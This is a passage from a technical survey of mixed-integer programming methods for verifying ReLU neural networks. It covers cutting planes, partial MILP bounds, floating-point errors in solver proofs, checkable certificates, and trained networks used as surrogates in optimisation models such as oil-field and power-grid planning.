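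The example network shows how this works. On the full square, the triangles give o = y1 + y2 − x1 ≤ 2, and the joint hull of the two neurons supplied the cut y1 + y2 ≤ x1 + 1. Since x1 + 1 − y1 − y2 is never negative, we can add any nonnegative multiple of it to the output:

o ≤ y1 + y2 − x1 + β·(x1 + 1 − y1 − y2) = (1 − β)·(y1 + y2 − x1) + β

For β between 0 and 1, the upper lines of the two ReLUs bound the bracket by 2, so the whole expression is at most 2 − β. This bound falls from 2 to the exact value of 1 as β rises from 0 to 1. If β exceeds 1, the outputs have negative coefficients, so the method uses the lower lines instead. With slopes of 1/2, the bound is then β, so it rises again. GCP-CROWN searches for a good β by gradient ascent, as β-CROWN does.

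Cuts from a MILP solver usually contain binary variables too, which ordinary bound propagation has eliminated. GCP-CROWN has to bring them back. Suppose that y has a coefficient of 1 in the expression to be maximised and that the cut contains the term q·z. For any π between 0 and 1, a weighted average of the two upper big-M constraints gives

y ≤ π·(s − l) + (u − π·(u − l))·z

The cut contributes −βq·z, so z cancels if

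π = (u − βq)/(u − l)

This leaves a line of slope π through the point (l, 0). The line is the slanted edge of the triangle when β = 0, and a positive β tilts it. If the formula gives a value outside [0, 1], the method uses the nearer endpoint and the worst value of z.

Even with the best multipliers, the bound may fall short of the optimum of the LP with the same cuts, because the formula for π handles each neuron separately. In exchange, the whole calculation runs on a GPU.

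### Cuts from a commercial solver

Zhang and colleagues used CPLEX to generate the cuts because Gurobi can't export its own. They switched off branching in CPLEX so that it generated cuts only for the original problem, which are valid in every subproblem. CPLEX runs on the CPU while branch and bound runs on the GPU. The verifier collects any new cuts at each round without waiting for CPLEX to produce more. It takes the easiest subproblems first, leaving the harder ones until more cuts are available.

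Without cuts, GCP-CROWN is the same as β-CROWN. The table gives averages for 100 properties per classifier.

| Classifier | Time without cuts (seconds) | Time with cuts | Subproblems without cuts | Subproblems with cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 118 | 4.1 | 208,018 | 2,581 |
| Wide | 78 | 3.0 | 116,913 | 2,095 |
| Deep | 5.7 | 3.9 | 41 | 111 |

The verifier solved all 300 properties with cuts, but without them it ran out of time on three for Base and two for Wide. The figures without cuts come from an earlier publication, so part of the speedup may be due to hardware, but the 80-fold drop in subproblems on Base can't be due to a faster machine. On Deep, which was already easy, the search was larger with cuts.

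The cuts shorten the search but rarely make it unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues examined 39 hard properties from a competition benchmark, each requiring a lower bound of at least zero. The average bound before branching was −2.54. Adding an average of 1,683 cuts per property raised it by 0.51, which was enough to prove only four of the properties without branching.

More than 99% of these cuts linked variables from several layers, and every cut contained a binary variable. The joint relaxations of Singh and colleagues relate only neurons within a single layer. In the 2022 competition, α,β-CROWN with GCP-CROWN proved 25 of the 30 properties in a new sample from this benchmark. MN-BaB, which uses joint relaxations, came second with 19.

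### Cuts from branches already refuted

A MILP solver may not return any cuts for a large network before time runs out. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, therefore obtain cuts from the search itself. Their method, BICCOS, uses subproblems that the verifier has already refuted, meaning that it has proved they contain no violation. The new inequality excludes the combination of neuron states that defined the subproblem:

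(sum of z over its active neurons) − (sum of z over its inactive neurons) ≤ (number of active neurons) − 1

For example, if the verifier refutes the case in which neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive, the cut is z1 + z3 ≥ 1.

In the example network with x1 limited to [0, 1], both input sums range from −1 to 2 and the triangle bound on o is 5/3, which doesn't prove that o ≤ 1.5. If neuron 1 is inactive, then y1 = 0 and the bound falls to 4/3. This refutes the inactive case, so the verifier adds the cut z1 ≥ 1. A second search that starts with neuron 2 finds the same bound when that neuron is inactive, and adds z2 ≥ 1. With both cuts, the original problem needs no further branching, because o = x1 when both neurons are active, and x1 is at most 1.

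Bound propagation reaches this result by raising the multipliers on the cuts. A multiplier of 1/2 on each cut raises the slope of each upper line from 2/3 to 5/6 and lowers the bound on o from 5/3 to 4/3. Multipliers of 1 raise the slopes to 1 and lower the bound to 1.

Unlike ordinary cuts, these inequalities can remove feasible inputs. At (0, 1), neuron 2 is inactive and the network outputs 1, but z2 ≥ 1 excludes this input. The exclusion is safe when checking whether o can exceed 1.5, because o is at most 4/3 when neuron 2 is inactive. The verifier could not reuse the cut for the stricter claim o ≤ 1.2, because a bound of 4/3 does not rule out a violation in the inactive case.

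Within a single search tree, an inferred cut doesn't help at first, because every other branch differs from the refuted one in at least one split and so already satisfies the cut. BICCOS strengthens the cut by dropping the splits that improved the bound least and computing the bound again. Suppose the refuted branch had neurons 1, 2 and 3 inactive, which gives z1 + z2 + z3 ≥ 1. If making neurons 2 and 3 inactive is enough to refute the branch, the cut becomes z2 + z3 ≥ 1. The new cut also constrains branches where neuron 1 is active. There it excludes fractional points such as z2 = z3 = 0.4, and once the search makes neuron 2 inactive, neuron 3 has to be active.

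BICCOS repeats this until the proof fails. It explores branches near the root first because they involve fewer splits and so give stronger cuts. Before the main search, it can grow several shallow trees that share their cuts, as in the example.

Zhou, Brix and colleagues reran β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN, so their comparison is better controlled than the earlier one. The table shows the percentage of problems each method verified, out of 30 in the first row and 200 in each of the others. The full version of BICCOS decides for each problem set whether to grow several trees and whether to add cuts from a MILP solver.

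| Problems | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS, inferred cuts only | BICCOS, full version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 2022 competition | 66.7 | 83.3 | 73.3 | 86.7 |
| Photographs, CNN-B-Adv | 47.5 | 49.0 | 52.0 | 54.5 |
| Digits, CNN-A-Adv | 71.0 | 70.5 | 76.5 | 75.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 2024 competition | 59.5 | 59.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 2024 competition | 67.5 | 67.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 |

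The solver's cuts helped most on the competition problems in the first row, where they did better than inferred cuts alone. On the last two sets, whose networks have 14 to 32 million parameters, they gave no improvement. Inferred cuts helped there by only five or six problems out of 200.

In the ablation by Zhou, Brix and colleagues, adding the search over several trees to the inferred cuts changed the results on the sets of 200 by at most one percentage point, and sometimes lowered them. This result gives little support to their claim that searching several trees boosts performance significantly. Most of the gain over β-CROWN on the large networks therefore comes from inferring and strengthening the cuts.

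### MILP bounds for early neurons

Refined β-CROWN uses MILP before the search instead of during it. According to Liao and colleagues, it bounds neurons in the early layers with a full MILP encoding, then starts the β-CROWN search from these bounds. The MILPs for early neurons are relatively small because few layers come before them.

On a digit classifier with five layers of 100 neurons, refined β-CROWN, which uses MILP bounds, left 13% of images undecided and took an average of 92 seconds. Without those bounds, α,β-CROWN left 50% undecided even with a limit of 2,000 seconds. These figures cover only 100 images, but Wang and colleagues had found a similar undecided rate for refined β-CROWN, 14.3%, on a larger set.

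The method is practical only for networks with up to about 2,000 ReLUs, because solving each full MILP can become very slow. BaVerLy, the verifier in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), also computes early neuron bounds with MILP, but it verifies several images together.

### Partial MILP, layer by layer

Liao and colleagues use MILP throughout the network but give each problem only a few binary variables. Their method, partial MILP, computes bounds as follows:

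1. It bounds the first layer with interval arithmetic.
2. For a neuron in the next layer, it solves an LP that maximises the neuron's input sum with all earlier unstable ReLUs relaxed.
3. It uses the LP solution to score the earlier neurons and selects the K with the highest scores.
4. It solves the problem again with binary variables for those K neurons and triangles for the rest. The result is the upper bound, and a corresponding calculation gives the lower bound.
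5. When it has bounded every neuron in the layer, it moves to the next layer and uses the new bounds in the constraints.

This is a form of OBBT. Each MILP requires solving at most 2^K LPs, so for fixed K the number of LPs grows linearly with the number of neurons. Zhao and colleagues limit the work differently, using windows that keep every binary variable within a few consecutive layers.

For the classifier with five layers of 100 neurons, K is at least 48 in the second layer, 21 in the third, 11 in the fourth and 6 in the fifth. Because the MILPs grow with depth, Liao and colleagues reduced K in later layers to keep the time per layer roughly constant. They used at least 14 binary variables for each output. The program can add up to three more neurons for each bound if their scores are high enough.

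The following test shows the effect of K in the third layer of this classifier for one image. The width is the average distance between a neuron's lower and upper bounds.

| Binary variables per MILP | Average width | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.76 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 1.37 | 22.5 |
| 21 | 1.13 | 47.6 |
| 29 | 1.00 | 373 |
| 116 (all) | 0.90 | 3,300 |

With 21 binary variables, partial MILP achieved almost three quarters of the possible improvement in about 1.4% of the time. Stopping a full MILP early is less effective. In another test, partial MILP with six binary variables gave an average width of 2.80 in 21 seconds, while a full MILP with the same bounds for earlier layers took 407 seconds to reach the same width.

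### Scores from a single LP solution

The choice of neurons determines whether so few binary variables are enough. Suppose the LP in step 2 gives an earlier neuron the input sum ŝ and the output ŷ, and the neuron feeds into the target with weight w. If it lies in the layer just before the target, its score is

w·(ŷ − ReLU(ŝ))

This is how much the target's input sum would fall if we corrected only the neuron's output. If w is negative, the output in the LP solution is already the smallest that the triangle allows, which is the true output, so the score is 0. An older rule by Huang and colleagues multiplied |w| by the width of the neuron's bounds and could give such a neuron a high score.

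For a neuron two layers back, the method passes the correction through the layer in between. Where an intermediate neuron has a positive weight on the target, the LP puts its output on the upper edge of its triangle, so the method multiplies the change by the slope u/(u − l). Where the weight is negative, the intermediate neuron follows the ReLU, and changes to its input below zero have no effect. The score is the sum of the resulting changes to the target. Liao and colleagues call this "solution-aware scoring" because the same neuron can have different scores for different LP solutions.

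They prove that the score is never smaller than the improvement from making that one neuron binary. Making a neuron with a score of 0 binary therefore can't improve the bound by itself, though it may in combination with others. In the example network on the full square, the LP can reach its maximum of o = 2 at any input. Suppose it returns (1, 1). Neuron 1 then has ŝ = 2 and ŷ = 2, which is correct, so its score is 0. Neuron 2 has ŝ = 0 and ŷ = 1, so its score is 1. Yet a binary variable for neuron 2 alone leaves the bound at 2, and reducing it to 1 takes binary variables for both neurons. If the LP had returned (1, −1), the two scores would have been reversed.

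For one image on CNN-B-Adv, ten binary variables selected by this rule gave bounds as tight as 22 selected with scores adapted from branch-and-bound rules, and four gave bounds as tight as 24 selected by the older rule. The results for a second image were similar.

### Results on networks that resist branch and bound

Liao and colleagues tested partial MILP as the second stage of a verifier called Hybrid MILP. The verifier first runs α,β-CROWN for 10 seconds, or 30 seconds on the two largest networks in the table below, then uses partial MILP only on the images that remain undecided. The table gives the percentage of 100 images that each method left undecided and, in brackets, the average time per image in seconds.

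| Network | ReLUs | α,β-CROWN, 2,000-second limit | Refined β-CROWN | Hybrid MILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 5 layers of 100 | 500 | 50 (1,026) | 13 (92) | 13 (46) |
| Digits, 5 layers of 200 | 1,000 | 46 (930) | 9 (80) | 8 (71) |
| Digits, 8 layers of 100 | 800 | 58 (1,163) | 21 (102) | 15 (61) |
| Digits, 8 layers of 200 | 1,600 | 54 (1,083) | 16 (83) | 8 (78) |
| Digits, 6 layers of 500 | 3,000 | 50 (1,002) | could not run | 10 (402) |
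| Photographs, CNN-B-Adv | 16,634 | 20 (373) | could not run | 11 (417) |

Giving α,β-CROWN more time helped little. On the first network, raising its limit from 10 to 2,000 seconds reduced the share of undecided instances only from 57% to 50%. Each extra level of branching can double the number of subproblems it has to process, while the number it can process grows only in proportion to the time limit.

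On the first network, a full MILP verified 40% of the images, the same share as α,β-CROWN, but took an average of 6,100 seconds, about six times as long. The full MILP and the pure branch-and-bound search both performed much worse than the two combinations.

Refined β-CROWN and Hybrid MILP did equally well on that network, which suggests that accurate neuron bounds matter more there than the rule for choosing binary variables. The rule saves time and becomes more important as networks grow. On an eight-layer network, refined β-CROWN could compute full MILP bounds for only a fraction of the neurons and left more images undecided.

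Liao and colleagues chose these networks because they are hard to verify. On a residual network with 107,496 ReLUs, trained to be easy to verify, α,β-CROWN resolved every image in an average of two seconds, leaving none for partial MILP. The results therefore don't show that partial MILP would improve a typical competition score. With only 100 images per network, a difference such as 8% against 9% is one image, while the improvement on CNN-B-Adv is nine. Liao and colleagues also set the number of binary variables by hand for these networks, so a new network might need its own tuning.

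### Comparisons that nobody has run

Liao and colleagues did not run GCP-CROWN because they had no access to CPLEX. They relied on published results, in which cuts increased the share of verified images on CNN-B-Adv by two percentage points. From these results, they concluded that their own method was significantly more accurate. They also claim that there is no alternative to partial MILP for hard problems and that other methods are more than ten times slower. Their table contradicts the second claim for the smaller networks, where refined β-CROWN took at most twice as long.

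The BICCOS results also cast doubt on the claim for CNN-B-Adv. Zhou, Brix and colleagues verified 54.5% of their 200 images and an attack ruled out another 35%, leaving 10.5% undecided. Partial MILP left 11% undecided on a different set of 100 images. BICCOS had a limit of 200 seconds per image, less than half of Hybrid MILP's average time. The different images and hardware prevent an exact comparison, but partial MILP has no clear lead on this network. Neither study tested cuts of this kind on the fully connected digit classifiers, where partial MILP made its largest improvement over α,β-CROWN.

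No independent group appears to have repeated the partial MILP experiments. The rerun of GCP-CROWN came within two percentage points of the original results on CNN-B-Adv and the digit classifier CNN-A-Adv, but Huan Zhang worked on both studies.

Cuts remain in use. The 2026 version of α,β-CROWN, as Ladner and colleagues describe it, includes both GCP-CROWN and BICCOS.

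## Numerical error in solver-based proofs

The big-M encoding is exact in real arithmetic, but commercial MILP solvers use floating-point numbers, which keep about 16 significant digits, and accept solutions that slightly violate the constraints. Jia and Rinard report in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) that numerical error caused complete verifiers to give wrong answers in tests.

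A verifier's answer can be wrong for three separate reasons:

- Solver error: the solver's answer differs from the exact answer to the MILP.
- Inference rounding: the MILP describes the network in real arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds after every operation.
- Coding errors: the verifier's program contains a mistake, such as reading the weights in the wrong order.

A false proof is more dangerous than a false counterexample because it comes with no input to test. The user can easily detect a false counterexample by running the reported input through the deployed network.

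### A binary variable that is almost zero

According to Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling*, the solver by default treats a constraint as satisfied if the solution violates it by at most 0.000001, and treats a variable's value as an integer if it is within 0.00001 of the nearest integer.

Suppose a neuron has the bounds −10,000 and 10,000 and an input sum of −1, so its true output is 0. The solver may set z to 0.00001 and treat it as 0. The constraint y ≤ u·z then becomes

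y ≤ 10,000 × 0.00001 = 0.1

The other upper limit, y ≤ s − l·(1 − z), is almost 9,999 here, so y can reach 0.1. The same error can occur with active neurons. If z is 0.99999, the solver treats it as 1, and y can exceed s by −l × 0.00001, which is again 0.1.

The error is proportional to the bounds. With bounds of −100 and 100, it is at most 0.001. Zhao and colleagues measured average bound widths on digit classifiers. At those widths, if the bounds are symmetric around zero, the error would be at most about 0.01 with interval bounds and 0.0003 with α-CROWN bounds. A stable neuron has no binary variable, so it has no error of this kind.

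In the example network, the bounds are −2 and 2, so each ReLU output can be too high by 0.00002. The solver could report at most about 1.00004 for o, whose true maximum is 1. If a modeller replaced the bounds with −1,000,000 and 1,000,000, each output could be too high by 10. At the input (−1, 0), the solver could then report o = 21 and a violation of o ≤ 1.5, although the network outputs 1 there.

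Plate and colleagues rescaled the network to narrow the bounds, but this doesn't reduce the error that reaches the next layer, because that layer's larger weights scale the error back up.

A user can lower the integrality tolerance, but Gurobi warns that this often slows the solver considerably and has limited success. It recommends the IntegralityFocus setting, which makes the solver spend more effort avoiding solutions that exploit the tolerance. A user can also state the rule "if z = 0, then y = 0" as a logical implication, as Fischetti and Jo did. This may give more accurate solutions but often takes longer.

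### Growth through later layers

An error in one neuron's output enters the next layer multiplied by a weight. The ReLU itself never increases the difference between two input values, so a simple formula bounds the growth. Let E be the largest error in the outputs of one layer, W the largest sum of absolute weights of any neuron in the next, and M the largest absolute bound there. With an integrality tolerance of 0.00001, the largest error in the next layer is at most

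W·E + 0.00001·M

For example, with W = 5 and M = 100 in every layer, the limit is 0.001 after the first layer, 0.006 after the second, 0.031 after the third and 0.156 after the fourth. Constraint violations can add a little more.

These are worst-case figures, because they assume every neuron has the largest possible error in the most harmful direction. Gurobi says its solver accepts solutions that are feasible only within the tolerances but doesn't explicitly search for them. But an error of 0.156 could change the result for an image whose two highest class scores differ by 0.1.

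### How a solver can miss a real violation

The integrality tolerance lets the solver accept extra solutions, so by itself it tends to produce false counterexamples. False proofs can arise when rounding removes true solutions.

Numerical error can arise before the solver starts. Suppose a program rounds neuron bounds to the nearest two decimal places. If a neuron's input sum can reach 0.004, the program records an upper bound of 0.00 and treats the neuron as inactive. The MILP then leaves out the inputs that make the neuron active, or gives them the wrong output. Real programs keep many more digits, but they can make the same kind of error on a smaller scale.

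Rounding inside the solver can also make a solvable problem appear to have no solution. Gurobi demonstrates this on an LP with 975 constraints and 2,172 variables by randomly changing the units of the variables, which doesn't change the exact optimum. With factors of up to 1,000, the solver found the same optimum. With factors of up to 10 million, it still reported the right value, but warned that the solution badly violated the constraints. With factors of up to 100 million, it stopped almost at once and reported "Infeasible or unbounded model". If a verifier treated such a result as showing that no violation exists, it would certify a property without a valid proof.

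Gurobi recommends keeping the coefficients within six orders of magnitude. A network with weights as small as 0.000001 and big-M coefficients of 10,000 spans ten orders. Tjeng and colleagues suggested that pruning the network by setting tiny weights to zero could reduce both numerical problems and verification time. But pruning does not reliably prevent numerical problems, since Jia and Rinard mention pruned networks for which MIPVerify returned "not a number".

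For LPs, a user can check optimality from the solution and its dual values. MILPs have no equally simple check, and Gurobi states that it can't provide a mathematical proof that the solution it returns is optimal.

### Rounding in the deployed network

Even an exact answer to the MILP may not hold for the network that runs in practice. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Software libraries and processors may add a neuron's inputs in different orders, so the same weights can produce slightly different scores on two machines.

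Networks often use single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits. Standard error analysis bounds the rounding error in a sum of n products by roughly n/2^24 times the sum of the products' absolute values. With 784 inputs, the factor is about 0.005%. In half precision, which keeps about three digits, the factor is n/2^11, or 38%. A guarantee based on this worst case is almost useless, although typical errors are much smaller. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) finds that guarantees proved in real arithmetic can fail in floating-point execution, especially in half precision, and derives conditions that allow for rounding.

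A MILP can allow for it too. If rounding changes a neuron's input sum by at most e, the modeller can write

s = w·h + b + r, with −e ≤ r ≤ e

The additional variable r is continuous, so it doesn't directly add another binary choice. But it widens the neuron bounds, and the solver may find violations that no actual combination of rounding errors can produce.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) present a tool called FMIPVerify in *Sound Floating-Point Neural Network Verification with MILP*. It encloses the results of floating-point operations in intervals of real numbers, then verifies the resulting network with a MILP. They report that it verified floating-point ReLU networks significantly better than MIPVerify. The method accounts for rounding during inference, but it still depends on a reliable MILP solver.

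Another option is to deploy a network that uses only integer arithmetic, where the order of additions doesn't affect the result as long as no number exceeds the processor's range. In *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, Mistry, Saha and Biswas encode such networks exactly, including their rounding rules. They tested the encoding with Gurobi on classifiers for variants of the standard digit images. The exact encoding removes the mismatch between the model and the deployed network, but the solver's tolerances remain.

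Program verifiers can also check the network's code directly. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight general-purpose program verifiers on 912 examples, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers solved 11% of the examples correctly and gave wrong answers on 3%. CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but also gave 121 wrong ones. ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones, but it ran out of time or memory on the other 750 examples.

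### Safety margins and directed rounding

The simplest protection against small errors is a safety margin. To show that o ≤ 1.5, a verifier can try to prove o ≤ 1.4, and the original claim then holds as long as the total error is below 0.1. MIPVerify has a setting that requires a wrong class to win by a given amount. To use it as a safety margin, users would need to make this amount negative, so that near-violations also count.

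A margin adds no variables, but the verifier can no longer prove properties that hold by less than the margin. The margin also gives a guarantee only if there is a proven limit on the error. Even with a margin, a badly scaled model can produce a false "infeasible" result.

Directed rounding keeps the neuron bounds valid by rounding up after every operation when computing u and down when computing l. In the two-decimal example, the upper bound of 0.004 becomes 0.01, so the neuron correctly remains unstable. The bounds become slightly wider, and the program needs separate calculations for the two rounding directions.

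Some incomplete verifiers already track rounding this way. In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot report preliminary results for a GPU version of sound interval arithmetic that they are still developing. Jia and Rinard suggest extending directed rounding to the MILP solver and to all the calculations that produce the MILP. The resulting verifier would never certify a false property but might leave some borderline cases undecided.

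### Exact rational solvers

Every finite floating-point number is a fraction whose denominator is a power of two, so a program can convert trained weights to fractions without error. A solver that calculates with fractions needs no tolerances. It is slower because the numbers get longer as it calculates. The product of two 24-bit numbers can need 48 bits, and further operations can add more.

*The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025) describes an exact mode for the open-source solver SCIP that combines exact and floating-point calculations to save time. On general MILP problems, the exact mode was three to four times slower than ordinary SCIP with the same features, and about ten times slower than SCIP with its default settings. These tests did not include neural networks, so the slowdown on a verification problem could be quite different.

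An exact solver also needs a correct model. Jia and Rinard note that the calculations that produce the neuron bounds must be exact or conservative. They add that the result applies only to a network that runs in exact arithmetic, and that they knew of no deep-learning library that provided it. Even with an exact solver, a proof must therefore allow for rounding during inference.

### Certificates that a separate program can check

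*Safe and Verified Gomory Mixed Integer Cuts in a Rational MIP Framework* (2023) argues that a solver contains too much code for a full proof of correctness to be realistic. Instead, the solver can output a certificate for each answer that a much simpler program can check. This guards against rounding and coding errors in the solver.

For an LP without a solution, the certificate is a list of nonnegative multipliers. Suppose a verifier claims that o ≤ 2.5 in the example network. A violation with o ≥ 2.5 would have to satisfy the upper edges of the two triangles and the violation condition:

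y1 − x1/2 − x2/2 ≤ 1

y2 − x1/2 + x2/2 ≤ 1

−y1 − y2 + x1 ≤ −2.5

Multiplying each of the three inequalities by 1 and adding them gives 0 ≤ −0.5, which is impossible, so these multipliers prove the claim. A checker can confirm this using only addition and multiplication of fractions. For the stricter claim o ≤ 1.5, the earlier search ended in four cases. Each needs its own certificate, and the checker must also confirm that the four cases cover every setting of the binary variables.

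Gokavarapu proposed in December 2025 that every step of a ReLU verifier, including the derivation of neuron bounds and cuts, should produce such a certificate. The solver can still use floating-point arithmetic, because the checker accepts only what it can confirm with fractions. Rounding the multipliers may leave small terms that should have cancelled. If 0.0000001·x1 remains and x1 lies in [−1, 1], the checker can allow for it by weakening the right-hand side by 0.0000001.

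Gokavarapu also proves that an infeasible LP with d variables has a certificate with at most d + 1 nonzero multipliers. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and 300 ReLU outputs, so 306 multipliers are enough for each case if the model has no other variables. The number of cases can still grow exponentially. Gokavarapu gives hand-worked examples with one or two ReLUs but no computational experiments.

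*Verifying Integer Programming Results* (2016) introduced VIPR, a certificate format for general MILPs. A VIPR certificate lists the steps of a proof so that a checker can confirm them one by one. Each step adds constraints together, combines cases, or rounds a right-hand side down when all the variables and coefficients are integers. For example, z1 + z2 ≤ 1.5 becomes z1 + z2 ≤ 1. SCIP's exact mode can write VIPR certificates.

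The checker can also contain mistakes. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates* (2023) shows that viprchk, a checker for VIPR, accepted invalid certificates.

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes tests of certificates on the ACAS Xu networks with Marabou, which does not rely on a MILP encoding. The check failed for 77 individual cases, although the overall answers were correct. Marabou's own checker uses floating-point arithmetic, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes, so it doesn't fully eliminate rounding errors.

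*Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) replaced Marabou's proof checker with one written in Imandra, a language that also supports proofs about programs. On ACAS Xu proofs, the fastest full check took about 150 times as long as Marabou's own check. Skipping the checks on intermediate results cut this to about twice as long, but left those results unconfirmed. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) later proved the core of such a checker correct.

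## Optimisation models that contain a trained network

The second use of the encoding is to embed a trained network in a larger decision problem. This is useful when a simulation runs too slowly to sit inside an optimiser, or when a process has been measured but nobody can describe it with equations. A network trained on the simulation's output or the measurements stands in for the simulation or process, and is called a surrogate. The constraints that encode the network go into a MILP alongside the costs, capacities and other rules of the problem. This approach is known as constraint learning.

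An older kind of surrogate divides the input space into small pieces and interpolates between data points on each one. Grimstad and Andersson show that a regular grid with ten intervals per input has 200 pieces for two inputs, at least 5,000 for three, and almost 15 billion for seven. A ReLU network is also piecewise linear, but it can learn from irregularly spaced data, and training determines where the boundaries between its pieces lie.

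### A limit on a predicted value

Suppose the example network predicts a plant's emissions o from two settings, x1 and x2, each in [−1, 1]. The plant has to keep its emissions at or below 0.5, and its running cost is 3 − 2·x1 − x2. The larger model is

minimise 3 − 2·x1 − x2

subject to o ≤ 0.5 and the big-M constraints of both neurons

Since o = max(|x1|, |x2|), the minimum objective value is 1.5, attained at x1 = x2 = 0.5. The LP relaxation already gives this answer because it is exact for upper limits on o.

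Now let o be a predicted quality score that must be at least 0.5, and let the cost to minimise be |x1| + |x2|, which can be made linear with two extra variables. The true minimum is 0.5, for instance at (0.5, 0). But the relaxation allows o = 2 at the centre of the square, so its minimum cost is 0. Fixing one binary variable still allows o = 1 there, so the lower bound on the cost stays at 0 until the solver has fixed both. The same network can therefore be easy or hard to embed, depending on whether its output has an upper or a lower limit. Most networks mix positive and negative weights, and their relaxations are loose in both directions.

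### Wide input ranges and scarce solutions

A robustness question covers a small box around one image, while an optimisation model usually covers every setting the plant could use. Few neurons are stable over that wider range. In the digit classifier that Tjeng and colleagues verified, an average of 121 of 4,804 neurons were unstable. In *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, Tsay (2026) trained networks with five layers of 25 neurons to approximate standard test functions over their whole domains. With ordinary training, practically all 125 neurons were unstable, and Gurobi could not find the minimum of these networks within 30 minutes.

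The solver also has to find a good solution, not just compare a bound with a threshold. A plant operator, for example, needs a good setting even if the solver can't prove it is the best. Finding any valid setting can be hard when the model restricts the network's output. Every allowed input gives a valid candidate in verification, but almost none does when the output has to equal a fixed value.

Grimstad and Andersson tested such restrictions on pairs of networks that approximate random quadratic functions. The solver minimised the output of one network while keeping the other's output at a fixed level. With up to three inputs, interval bounds gave the shortest total times. With six inputs and 160 ReLUs per network, the solver using interval bounds solved only two of five problems in ten minutes. Using bounds from MILPs over the preceding layers, each limited to one second, it solved all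 five in an average of 274 seconds, including 196 seconds to compute the bounds.

### Ten networks in an oil-production model

Their main application is an offshore field with eight wells. To produce as much oil as possible, the operator can shut each well or send its flow through one of two risers, the pipelines from the seabed to the platform. Eight small networks predict the flow from each well at a given pressure, and two larger ones predict the pressure at the top of each riser, which has to equal a fixed value. The networks were trained on data from a simulator of oil, gas and water flow, and their average errors are below 1%.

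Grimstad and Andersson built the model twice, once with shallow networks and once with deep ones. In both versions, each well network has 40 ReLUs and each riser network has 100. Together with 16 routing decisions, this gives 536 binary variables. The solver had a one-hour limit, which started after the bounds were computed. Times are in seconds.

| Neuron bounds | Shallow: bounds | Shallow: solving | Deep: bounds | Deep: solving |
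|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.3 | 3,600, gap 7.5% | 0.3 | 3,600, no solution |
| LPs | 1.3 | 3,600, gap 4.7% | 1.4 | 3,600, no solution |
| MILPs over earlier layers, 60 seconds each | 19 | 2,383 | 220 | 3,600, no solution |
| Full MILPs, 60 seconds each | 613 | 20 | 3,543 | 57 |
| Full MILPs, no limit | 613 | 20 | 10,161 | 5 |

With the shallow networks, the solver found the best production plan with every kind of bound, and only the proof of optimality was missing. An operator who didn't need that proof could have used interval bounds. With the deep networks, the solver had found no plan after an hour when it used the weaker bounds. The five-second solve is attractive if the operator reoptimises often and can reuse the bounds.

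A traditional model of the same field, which used interpolation, did worse. It had only 90 binary variables but 718,656 continuous ones, and the solver ran out of memory before finding a solution. The networks that worked were still small. Grimstad and Andersson put the practical limit for deep networks in this application at 100 hidden neurons per network, and consider the encoding unsuitable for networks with thousands. Later solvers and training methods have probably moved that limit.

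### Power grids, hydrogen and warehouses

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, trained networks to classify the operating points of a power grid as safe or unsafe. In their simplest cases, a point is safe if the grid stays within its limits even after any one of a chosen set of lines fails. Most of their questions concern verification, but in one they maximise the wind power that a small grid can accept while the network still classifies the operating point as safe. The network has four inputs and three layers of 50 neurons, and Gurobi solved the problem in about 12 seconds.

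The network for a larger grid had 17 inputs and four layers of 100 neurons. Gurobi could not determine within 50 minutes how far generation had to rise from zero before the network classified the grid as safe. After 80% of the weights were set to zero during further training, Gurobi solved the problem in 22 seconds with a constraint that balanced supply and demand. Accuracy on test data was 99.3% for the dense network and 99.7% for the sparse one.

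Chemical engineers use the same approach for whole plants. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* describes a reformer, which turns natural gas, steam and air into a gas rich in hydrogen. The network has 13 outputs and two inputs, the share of gas that bypasses the reactor and the ratio of gas to steam. The optimiser maximises the share of hydrogen in the product while keeping nitrogen at or below 34%. An unpruned network with about 10,000 weights and biases was manageable, but with larger ones the solver often reached the two-hour limit.

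Tsay uses a network to replace another optimisation problem. A company chooses which of 50 warehouses to open before it knows its customers' demand. Calculating the delivery cost for one choice and one demand scenario requires solving a second problem, and 250 of the 20,000 training samples reached a ten-minute limit. The network predicts 50 quantiles of the delivery cost from the choice of warehouses. The optimisation model can then minimise a mixture of the average cost and the average over the worst outcomes.

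### Solutions where the surrogate is wrong

A solver proves that a solution is optimal for the network, which may differ from the real process it models. The network's error at that solution can be much larger than its average error on test data, because the solver searches all allowed inputs for the best prediction, and a prediction may be best because it is wrong in the favourable direction.

In the wind-power question, the wind farm can produce up to 300 MW, and a direct calculation shows that the grid can safely accept 277.5 MW. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis's dense network classified 98.3% of test points correctly, but the optimum under its constraint was about 292 MW. Their sparse network classified 97.8% correctly and gave an optimum of 297 MW. In both solutions the other power plants and the variable load were at zero, so the remaining generator would have had to absorb the surplus.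 No real generator could do this, but each network classified its solution as safe.

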